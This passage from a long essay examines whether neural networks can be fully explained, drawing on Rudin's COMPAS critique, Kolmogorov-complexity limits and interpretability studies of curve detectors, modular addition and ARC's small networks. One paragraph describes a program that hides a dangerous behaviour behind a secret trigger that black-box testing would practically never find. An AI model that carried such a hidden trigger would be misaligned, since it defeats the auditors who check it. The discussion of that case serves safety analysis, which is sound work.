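A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to describe it for most purposes. Lillicrap and Kording thought this a misleading model for summarising a neural network, because the molecules in a gas are interchangeable and the units in a network are not. Swapping two molecules of the same kind changes nothing, so an average loses little, but averaging over a network's units would discard the differences between them, which are what the network has learned.

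But an average can be weighted to account for differences between units. Suppose half of a network's units become more active when a picture contains an animal, and the other half become less active by the same amount. The plain average of their activity is the same either way. If we first multiply the activity of the second half by −1, the average rises whenever there is an animal. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) describes a growing family of theories that follow learning through weighted averages over groups of neurons, such as how strongly a group's activity correlates with whatever matters for the task.

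Which averages matter depends on the network's design and how it learns, and theorists have only begun to work this out. Simon and colleagues expect such quantities to form the basis of a "mechanics" of learning, comparable to the branches of physics that ignore individual particles. They use the one-to-one map to explain why the theory should not describe everything. They also favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees, and admit that a mechanics of learning could not answer questions about meaning on its own. An engineer could use such a theory to predict how fast a network will learn, but it would be of little use to a safety auditor.

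The gas example is also a problem for the objection. Temperature and pressure don't specify where any particular molecule is, so they are far from a complete description. Yet physicists say they understand gases, and hardly anyone would tell them they have explained nothing. If they are right, the completeness premise is too strong as a general claim about explanation, even if networks turn out to have nothing like a temperature.

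### Between the weights and ordinary words

Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged two ways they could be wrong. Superhuman systems might understand what people cannot, or somebody might find an intermediate language for describing networks that is more compact than the weights and more exact than everyday speech. One sign that somebody had found such a language would be the ability to write a working network by hand, without training it.

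Eighteen months later, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for a small part of the image network InceptionV1, the units that respond to curves. They worked out how the network builds these units, layer by layer, from detectors for lines and edges. One of them then wrote a short program that set the weights of a new network according to this account, without copying the original weights. The new network had hundreds of units in five layers. When the researchers showed both networks artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, the new network's curve detectors responded much like those in InceptionV1.

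Their language of lines, edges, curves and ways of combining them was far more compact than the weights. However, the handmade version handled colours and textures less well, so it left out some of what the trained detectors do. The original account also missed curve detectors for some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found them by searching the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity in terms of separate features. Nobody had seen these detectors by looking at one unit at a time.

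## The argument that a fully faithful explanation is the model itself

If the handmade curve detectors had matched the trained ones on every picture, engineers could have discarded the trained ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wrote that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original.

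### Risk scores and three rules

Rudin was writing mainly about criminal justice. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and its scores influence decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. If typists get each entry wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

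People who explain such programs usually fit a second, simpler model to the program's predictions. If the simple model agrees with the program for 90 percent of defendants, it is wrong about the other 10 percent. Rudin argues that people who can't tell when the explanation is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the program.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced this one from data on Broward County, Florida:

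1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. Rudin suggested that the law should forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well readable models do.

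COMPAS is a good example of needless complication, but not of a model too complicated to explain. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be readable if its owner published it. Readable models do best when the data already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 percent. For a task like translating French, however, nobody has a list of rules that works as well as a language model.

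### Equal in output, different in form

"Equals the model" can mean that the explanation gives the same output on every input, or that it also reaches that output in the same way. Rudin relies on this distinction in discussing ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that the simple model might use race while COMPAS used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model could therefore reproduce COMPAS's outputs faithfully but compute them differently.

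Suppose a tangled network makes the same prediction as the CORELS rules for every possible defendant. The rules are then a perfect explanation of its outputs, and Rudin is right that courts could drop the network. But the explanation would have succeeded, and it would still be useful to people the network had already assessed, because it would show which facts about them would have had to be different to change the result. So Rudin's argument doesn't rule out a perfect explanation that is easier to read than the model. It implies only that whoever finds one should consider using it instead of the model.

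Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose looking for such changes of form systematically. Their example is a model that classifies animals and their colours. The original model entangles the two tasks, while the restructured version computes the same thing with a separate part for each. They want the new description to be shorter, but they add that its parts can be harder to interpret, so the change is worth making only if the reduction in length outweighs the extra difficulty.

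A model's form also affects how easily even a computer can answer questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares networks with decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test each input at most once on any path. Suppose a rejected applicant wants to know the smallest number of answers on a form that would have had to be different for the application to succeed. With a diagram, a computer can find this number in time that grows moderately with the diagram's size. With a network, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Counting how many ways of completing a half-filled form lead to acceptance is also easy for diagrams and hard for networks.

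The diagram for a given function may be much larger than a network that computes it, yet easier to query, which counts against the size premise.

### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

Several philosophers have challenged the assumption that an explanation must match its subject perfectly. If they are right, the completeness premise is false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin by pointing out that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity. Scientists often use idealizations, deliberate distortions such as a surface without friction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanatory model can give adequate understanding of a network without matching it perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, defends the more general view that departures from the truth can help scientists explain things.

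But a physicist who ignores friction has a good idea of when it matters, whereas someone with a simple model of COMPAS may not know where the model fails. Anyone who can run both models can partly solve this problem by comparing their predictions for a particular defendant and discarding the explanation if the predictions differ. If the predictions match, the explanation may still give the wrong reasons, as in the dispute about race, and comparing outputs won't reveal that.

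Others accept that a faithful explanation may be enormous but deny that this matters. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya, 2022) describes an argument by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that, on all four influential accounts of explanation they examined, complexity makes no difference to whether something counts as an explanation. If they are right, it is wrong to say that a huge explanation "explains nothing", though a defendant who couldn't follow it would be no better off.

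### A fixed amount of room

The problem may get worse as networks grow. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. If explanations can't exceed a certain size, they have to compress more as models grow. A page of text is about 2.5 kilobytes, so explaining GPT-2 small on one page means compressing its 250 megabytes by a factor of 100,000. For a terabyte of weights, the factor is 400 million. Pictures can sometimes convey more than text, but Sarkar expects any given kind of explanation to lose more detail as models get larger.

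This ratio compares the explanation to the weights, but the number of weights is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Duplicating every hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights would double both the network's size and the ratio without changing what the network does.

Sarkar concludes that explanation is probably falling behind model complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. An employee who was late because the bus was cancelled can explain this without describing the state of every neuron. The manager wants to know why the employee was late rather than on time, and the cancelled bus explains that. Sarkar adds that people mostly use technology for low-stakes work, where they may not need an explanation. He also doubts that it is always possible to follow Rudin's advice to build readable models.

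### The shortest program

Description length is a better measure of how much there is to explain. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the standard version, Kolmogorov complexity. For a function f, such as the one a network computes, K(f) is the number of bits in the shortest program, in some fixed language, that gives the correct output for every input. The choice of language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached, and the translator's length is the same for every program.

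Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is that any explanation significantly shorter than K(f) must give a different output from the network on at least one input. An explanation here is a function g that approximates f. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g is also a program for f.
3. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so K(g) is at least K(f).
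4. Therefore, if K(g) is less than K(f), g and f must differ somewhere.

The theorem is a precise version of Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation equals the model. It is correct and follows almost immediately from the meaning of "shortest". It sets a limit at the length of the shortest program, which may be much shorter than the network's file, so it does not establish Rao's conclusion that no representation simpler than a model can perfectly explain it.

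The weights of GPT-2 small and a short program that runs them total about two billion bits, so K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, is at most that. Finding a shorter program would lower this limit, but there is no general method for calculating K(f), because ruling out a shorter program can require knowing whether it will ever finish running. We may never know how close the shortest description of a large network is in length to its weights.

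AlphaZero's networks, for example, are large, but K(f) is small because a short training recipe regenerates the weights. Under the theorem, AlphaZero can therefore have a short and perfect explanation in Rao's sense, but that explanation may not help anyone understand a single move.

Rao also concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This conclusion requires that capable systems have no short description, but AlphaZero has one. It also requires that the error be more than negligible, but the theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input.

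### A rule and a table

The difference between K(f) and the size of the weights depends on what the network computes. Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, which is written max(0, x). With this operation, the larger of two numbers a and b is

a + max(0, b − a)

For 3 and 7, a + max(0, b − a) gives 3 + 4 = 7, and for 7 and 3 it gives 7 + 0 = 7. Suppose a network has 300 hidden units that each compute a scaled copy of max(0, b − a). One multiplies b by 2.31 and a by −2.31, and another uses 0.87 and −0.87. The output layer rescales the results so that they add up to max(0, b − a), and then adds a.

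The network has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight per unit, or about 900 weights in total, which take 28,800 bits at 32 bits each. The formula takes 12 characters without spaces, or 96 bits. Someone who saw only the list of weights might well think the network was doing something complicated, but the formula leaves nothing out, so the no-shortcut premise is false for this network.

Training would probably not make the copies add up to exactly one. If they added up to 1.000003, the network would return 7.000012 for 3 and 7, and the formula would be slightly wrong whenever b was larger than a. The theorem's strict standard requires a perfect explanation to reproduce such errors, including any rounding inside the computer. Few people would want that much precision, and readers can decide how much to ask for.

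At the other extreme are functions with no pattern at all. Consider a function that takes 10 bits and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and each can have either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. The number of programs shorter than 1,000 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1

Each program computes at most one of the functions. The share of functions with a description under 1,000 bits is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. For nearly all the functions, no description is much shorter than a list of the 1,024 answers.

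A network can compute any of these functions with one hidden unit for each possible input. Each unit needs ten incoming weights, a threshold and an outgoing weight, which makes 12,288 numbers, or about 393,000 bits. The table of answers is 384 times shorter, so even when a function has no pattern, its shortest description can be much shorter than the network. The table gives the network's output for every input, but such a function has no rule to discover.

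A language model must be somewhere between these extremes. The number of possible input texts for GPT-2 small has more than 4,800 digits, so its weights are already vastly shorter than a table of its answers would be. It also handles sentences it has never seen, which it could not do without picking up regularities.

We don't know how much shorter than the weights a complete description could be. Some savings are certain but tiny. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 3,072 hidden units whose order doesn't affect the output. A description that ignored their order could save about 31,000 bits per layer, or 374,000 bits in total, which is about 0.02 percent of the file. Larger savings would require finding out what the network has learned, as researchers have done for a few small networks that have short explanations.

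### How much length an error saves

An explanation that is wrong once in a trillion cases and one that is wrong half the time both fail the theorem's test. Rao therefore also defines the smallest error that an explanation of a given length can achieve, and the shortest length that can achieve a given error. Relaxing the limit on either length or error never increases the minimum of the other. An explanation that has to work only for inputs close to a particular case never needs to be longer than one that has to work everywhere, because the general explanation would also work for those inputs.

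The 10-bit functions show this trade-off when there is no pattern. If an explanation may be wrong on up to 10 of the 1,024 inputs, one description is good enough for about 2⁷⁸ functions. Covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions then takes at least 2¹⁰²⁴ ÷ 2⁷⁸ = 2⁹⁴⁶ descriptions, so a typical function still needs about 946 bits. The same calculation gives the other lengths below.

| Wrong answers allowed | Share of inputs | Approximate minimum length for a typical function |
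|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,020 bits |
| 10 | 1% | 950 bits |
| 51 | 5% | 740 bits |
| 102 | 10% | 550 bits |
| 256 | 25% | 200 bits |
| 512 | 50% | 1 bit |

In the last row, one bit is enough to record whether "yes" or "no" is the more common answer.

A function might follow a simple rule except on 20 arbitrary inputs. Ten bits are enough to identify an input, so listing the exceptions takes about 200 bits. Allowing errors on 2 percent of inputs makes the list unnecessary, which removes nearly all of the explanation's length. The theorem applies equally to a patternless function, but the same tolerance shortens that function's explanation by only about 14 percent. For a trained network, the trade-off between error and length is more informative than the theorem because it shows whether a short, nearly correct explanation exists.

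Gauderis and colleagues build this trade-off into their definition of a good explanation. They divide the description of a network into two parts:

length of the network's description = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does

They then look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay within a limit the user sets. The limit applies to each part the explanation covers as well as to the final output, so matching the outputs through a different computation isn't enough. They also let users measure errors only on the inputs that matter to them.

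Safety researchers can't always choose a generous limit. Suppose a program that reads 64-bit numbers follows a harmless rule, except that one secret number makes it do something dangerous. The rule is right on all but one of about 18 quintillion inputs, and 64 extra bits are enough to complete the description. The complete explanation is very short, but finding the secret number by trying a million a second could take more than 580,000 years. Looking inside the program might be much faster.

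### Does a complex task require a long explanation?

If nobody can calculate K(f), perhaps the difficulty of the task can tell us how long the explanation must be. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a result of this kind, which they call a quadrilemma. A complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

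surprise + length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest description of the right answer, given the question

Surprise measures how poorly the network predicted the right answer. If the network gave that answer a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The inequality holds because a complete explanation lets someone reconstruct the network's probabilities. A code based on those probabilities can then specify the right answer in about as many bits as the surprise. Together, the explanation and the code describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. When the network performs well, the surprise is small, so the explanation has to make up most of that length.

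However, an answer can always be described by writing it out in full, so the right-hand side is never much larger than the answer itself. If a network writes answers of 2,000 characters, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that, and if the network only answers yes or no, the required length is close to zero. The true minimum may be far higher, but this result doesn't establish that. The inequality can require longer explanations for networks that produce large images, whose outputs can run to millions of bits.

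Suzuki and Wang also defend a version of the size premise against the objection that a long explanation could be readable if it were regular, like "01" repeated a million times. They reply that anything so regular has a much shorter equivalent, in this case an instruction to repeat "01". This answers that example well, but a long text can be usable without being repetitive. Anyone can look up a number in a telephone directory, even though nobody could compress the directory to a page.

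Suzuki and Wang agree with Rudin that a complicated model can't have an explanation that is both perfect and readable, but they give nearly the opposite practical advice. Rudin would give up the complicated model where the stakes are high, whereas Suzuki and Wang would usually keep it, explain the parts that matter for the application, and design regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

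### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) goes further than Rao and argues that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. Cheng compares language models to expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s, in which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules.

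1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules could not cover everything the language model does, which contradicts step 2.

The term "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, including rules that someone might extract from a trained network, but the evidence for step 4 concerns only systems that people wrote by hand. Those systems' failure shows that interviewing specialists was a poor way to find the rules, but not that no such rules exist, just as the defeats of early chess programs didn't show that no program could beat a champion.

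Cheng also argues that language consists of discrete symbols while networks are continuous, so a description in words must lose something. But the networks people run store their weights with a finite number of digits, and their code is a set of discrete instructions. Together, the code and weights describe the network's behaviour on every input. The obstacle is that people can't read this description, not that it is discrete.

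Cheng also fails to rule out help from AI. Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model can't fully explain itself. But that theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove, and programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own complete code. Cheng further objects that if a larger system explained the model, someone would have to explain the larger system. People wouldn't need to explain the larger system if they can check its explanation without knowing how the system produced it.

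Even if no readable set of rules covered an entire language model, the part that can't be explained need not be the part that is valuable. A network that has memorised a patternless table of 1,024 answers has almost no explanation shorter than the table, and its abilities may be worthless. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, on the other hand, are useful to the network, and researchers understood them well enough to build a fairly good replacement by hand.

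A weaker and more plausible claim is that a simple explanation can match a network closely and still miss some of what makes it good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports an experiment with a network that predicted medical insurance costs. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, scored about 0.92 for how closely it matched the network's predictions. But it was worse than the network at predicting the actual costs, so some of the network's advantage was in the small part that the linear model failed to reproduce. A slightly longer explanation, with a few rules for special cases, might still have captured that part.

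## Small networks that have and have not been explained

Nobody knows how short a complete description of a language model could be. With much smaller networks, researchers can look for a short description and check whether it works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a network that had learned addition modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, the network outputs their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, much as a clock starts over after 12. For 50 and 80, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

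The network is a transformer, the design language models use, but with only one layer. In that layer, a mechanism called attention combines information about the two numbers, and 512 hidden units process the result. The number of weights can be calculated from the published dimensions.

| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Table that turns each of 113 numbers and the equals sign into a list of 128 numbers | 114 × 128 = 14,592 |
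| Table for the three positions in the input | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| Attention | 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 |
| Hidden units | 2 × 128 × 512 + 512 + 128 = 131,712 |
| Table that turns the result into a score for each possible answer | 113 × 128 = 14,464 |
| Total | 226,688 |

At 500 weights to a page, that is about 450 pages of decimals.

There are only 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them. It memorised these during the first 1,400 or so passes through the training data and did badly on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually developed a general method, though its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network had 226,688 weights throughout, but the later version has a much shorter description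 than the early one, which would probably have had to be described by listing the answers it had memorised.

### Adding on a circle

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works as follows.

1. It places each number on five circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360° × kn/113. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
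2. It adds the angles A and B of the two inputs, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It compares the total with the angle C of every possible answer, using cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. This is 1 when the angles coincide and less when they don't.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

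Take 50 + 80 on the circle with frequency 14. Since 14 × 50 = 700, which is six full turns of 113 and 22 left over, the number 50 is 22/113 of the way round, at 70.1°. In the same way, 80 is 103/113 of the way round, at 328.1°. The identities in step 2 give

cos(A + B) = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786

sin(A + B) = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at the same angle, because 14 × 17 = 238, which is two full turns of 113 with 12 left over. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn doesn't change the cosine or sine.

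One circle is not enough to single out 17. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on this circle, since 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn, so 9 and 25 score nearly as well as 17. The other circles separate them. The totals below assume that all five circles count equally, which is roughly true of the trained network.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
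| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 33, apart from 1, which ties with it.

### Testing the explanation

The last two steps amount to a formula with 11 numbers: the modulus, five frequencies and five coefficients that weight the circles. Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the scores the network gives to all 113 answers for all 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million scores in total.

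They also replaced the network's scores with the formula's and measured the loss, which is lower the more confidently a network gives right answers. The loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. One wrong answer among the 12,769 sums would have raised the average loss above 0.00005, so the formula must have answered every sum correctly.

The researchers also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, whereas removing everything except those five cut it by 70 percent. The output table depends mainly on ten directions in the hidden units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activity in those directions halved the loss, while removing it and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

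The no-shortcut premise is therefore false for this network if "everything it does" means the answers it gives, though it may be true if the phrase means every score to the last decimal. The formula does better than the network, so the two can't be identical, and nobody has a short account of the remaining 5 percent of the variance. An explanation that tolerates that error can leave out nearly all of the 450 pages, as with the function that followed a simple rule apart from 20 exceptions.

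The explanation also described the network's internal activity less exactly than its scores. Nanda and colleagues fitted each hidden unit's activity with a short, single-frequency formula. The fit accounted for more than 85 percent of the variance in 433 of the 512 units. Replacing those 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent, but the other 79 units remained as trained.

Part of this success was due to the task. As with the logic problems of 1995, researchers could check every possible input. Mathematicians had also known the trigonometric identities for centuries, so someone who noticed waves in the network's activity could guess what they were for.

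### The clock and the pizza

Within months, a second group reported that similar networks add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method above "Clock". That method has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues thought attention did this multiplying. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that it could only add the two inputs. These networks still learned the task, using a method the researchers called "Pizza".

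A clock face illustrates the method, which uses the midpoint between two hours marked on the rim. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 2 from the centre. For 12 and 4 it also lies towards 2, and for 10 and 6 it lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every such pair has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires averaging and absolute values, but not multiplying the inputs together.

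The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and a circle is then of little help. Mathematically, the score on each circle becomes

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in a network with fixed attention by removing all but one of its circles. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The network got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

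Some networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis.

The hidden units also remained partly unexplained. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the units produce by running every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that this provides no understanding of how the units do it. They studied Pizza networks and found that the hidden units for each circle together approximate the area under a curve:

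∫ max(0, cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C)

Here φ ranges over one full circle. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area, as when students estimate an integral by adding rectangles. A one-line formula therefore summarizes a few hundred units. Yip and colleagues used it to bound the error of this part of the network without trying every sum, with computation proportional to the number of weights. The pattern also held in 150 other networks.

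Two papers from 2025 then disputed that Clock and Pizza networks are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) described both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder leaves several candidates, and only one candidate fits both. The circles narrow the candidates in a similar way, but each circle favours some without fully ruling out the rest. In the example above, frequency 14 favours 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, and only 17 also scores well on all the other circles.

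McCracken and colleagues also calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their experimental results were consistent with this. If the modulus rose from 113 to its square, 12,769, the number of possible sums would rise by a factor of 12,769, but the network would need only about twice as many frequencies. An explanation of this kind therefore grows far more slowly than a table of answers.

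The other paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), went further. The researchers trained hundreds of networks and downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They plotted the inputs to that network's hidden units and found the filled disc of midpoints that is supposed to be typical of Pizza. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Some of their statistics assume that each hidden unit follows a simple wave formula, but the plot of the downloaded network does not depend on that assumption.

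If they are right, the 2023 explanation was probably wrong about how the network combines the two angles, even though it passed every test its authors devised. The parts of the explanation about the circles and the final sum of cosines still hold. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found the circular arrangement and calls it a robust regularity.

Researchers have since studied why training produces circles at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. In October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* still described the larger question as not fully answered, since showing that circles can solve the task does not show that training has to produce them. Lillicrap and Kording expected the learning process to be easier to understand than the trained network, but for modular addition the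 trained network has so far been the easier of the two.

### A network that fits on one page

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, released a set of much smaller networks that perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The announcement, Jacob Hilton's *AlgZoo*, describes them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

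ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is "third". The networks read the list one number at a time. At each step, a network calculates new values for its hidden units from their old values and the next number, replacing any negative result with zero. After the last number, it turns the hidden values into a score for each position. A network with d hidden units and a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights.

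| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's explanation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About one error in 13,000 | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network's task is to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand, using only weights of +1 and −1. One hidden unit ends up holding the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with any negative result replaced by zero. For 5 and 3, the units hold 0 and 2, and the output weights turn this into a higher score for the second position, where the 3 is. The trained network works nearly the same way, but some of its weights don't quite balance, so it can make a mistake when the two numbers are almost equal. From the size of the imbalance,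 ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

ARC defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its accuracy derived from the weights, without testing it on examples. It calls an explanation full if the unexpected facts the explanation relies on add up to no more bits than training had to get right. The explanation of the smallest network uses the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and two near-coincidences, each to within one part in 2,048 (11 bits each). ARC thinks the total, 40 bits, plausibly meets the standard, but this judgement is rough because nobody measured how much training had to get right.

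The network with 432 weights was much harder to explain. ARC found that two of its 16 hidden units together track the largest number so far. A third holds roughly the largest number so far minus the latest entry. Two more hold nearly the same quantity, but each leaves out one particular earlier entry when finding the largest. This is useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, the maximum changes only if 9 is left out, and it becomes 7.

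ARC used this idea to build another network by hand, which was right 99 percent of the time. It has 22 hidden units and 726 weights, so it is larger than the trained network, but it is easier to understand. This is evidence against the size premise. But the handmade network doesn't explain the trained one, because ARC could not match most of the trained units to handmade units. The method had worked on five units with few strong connections, but most of the other 11 had many. Small errors in the approximations also mattered more for the more complicated units.

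Readers of the announcement took up the challenge. One of them, in a comment that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, predicted the activity of four hidden units from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The fit accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance, but the commenter had not examined ten of the other units and only partly understood how the weights produced the pattern.

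Another reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit badly damaged the network's accuracy. Keane then kept only the two largest numbers in each list and set the rest to zero. On these simplified lists the network was always right, and its calculation reduced to a different 16 × 16 grid of numbers for each ordered pair of positions. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, so the grids contain 23,040 numbers, about 53 times the number of weights. Keane found that only two or three directions in each grid mattered much, so a shorter summary may exist. Hilton replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but asked for an accuracy estimate derived from the weights rather than from observation.

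All 432 weights fit on one page. The addition network has more than 500 times as many, yet researchers can explain it better, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to understand. According to the objection, a complete explanation would be as long as the network. Here that would be one page, and ARC would have welcomed an explanation of that length but did not have one.

The comparison is not quite fair, because ARC set a stricter standard. Nanda and colleagues did not try to account for the last 5 percent of the variance in the scores. A similarly relaxed one-sentence description of ARC's network, that it gives the position of the second-largest number, is right 95.3 percent of the time. The hard part is explaining the other 4.7 percent and how the network gets the rest right. Its task is also less tidy than modular addition, which has a finite number of inputs and fits the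 long-established mathematics of circles and waves. ARC's network may not use a comparably neat method.

Four months later, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reported success with a different type of network. Its method tracks how each layer changes the statistics of the activity and predicts a network's average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But these networks were very wide and had random weights, which makes them more like the gas that Lillicrap and Kording dismissed as a model. Individual differences average out in both, but they are most of what there is to explain in a trained network with 16 hidden units.

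### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even a network small enough to search exhaustively may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only 18 connections, so they could test every possible circuit in it.

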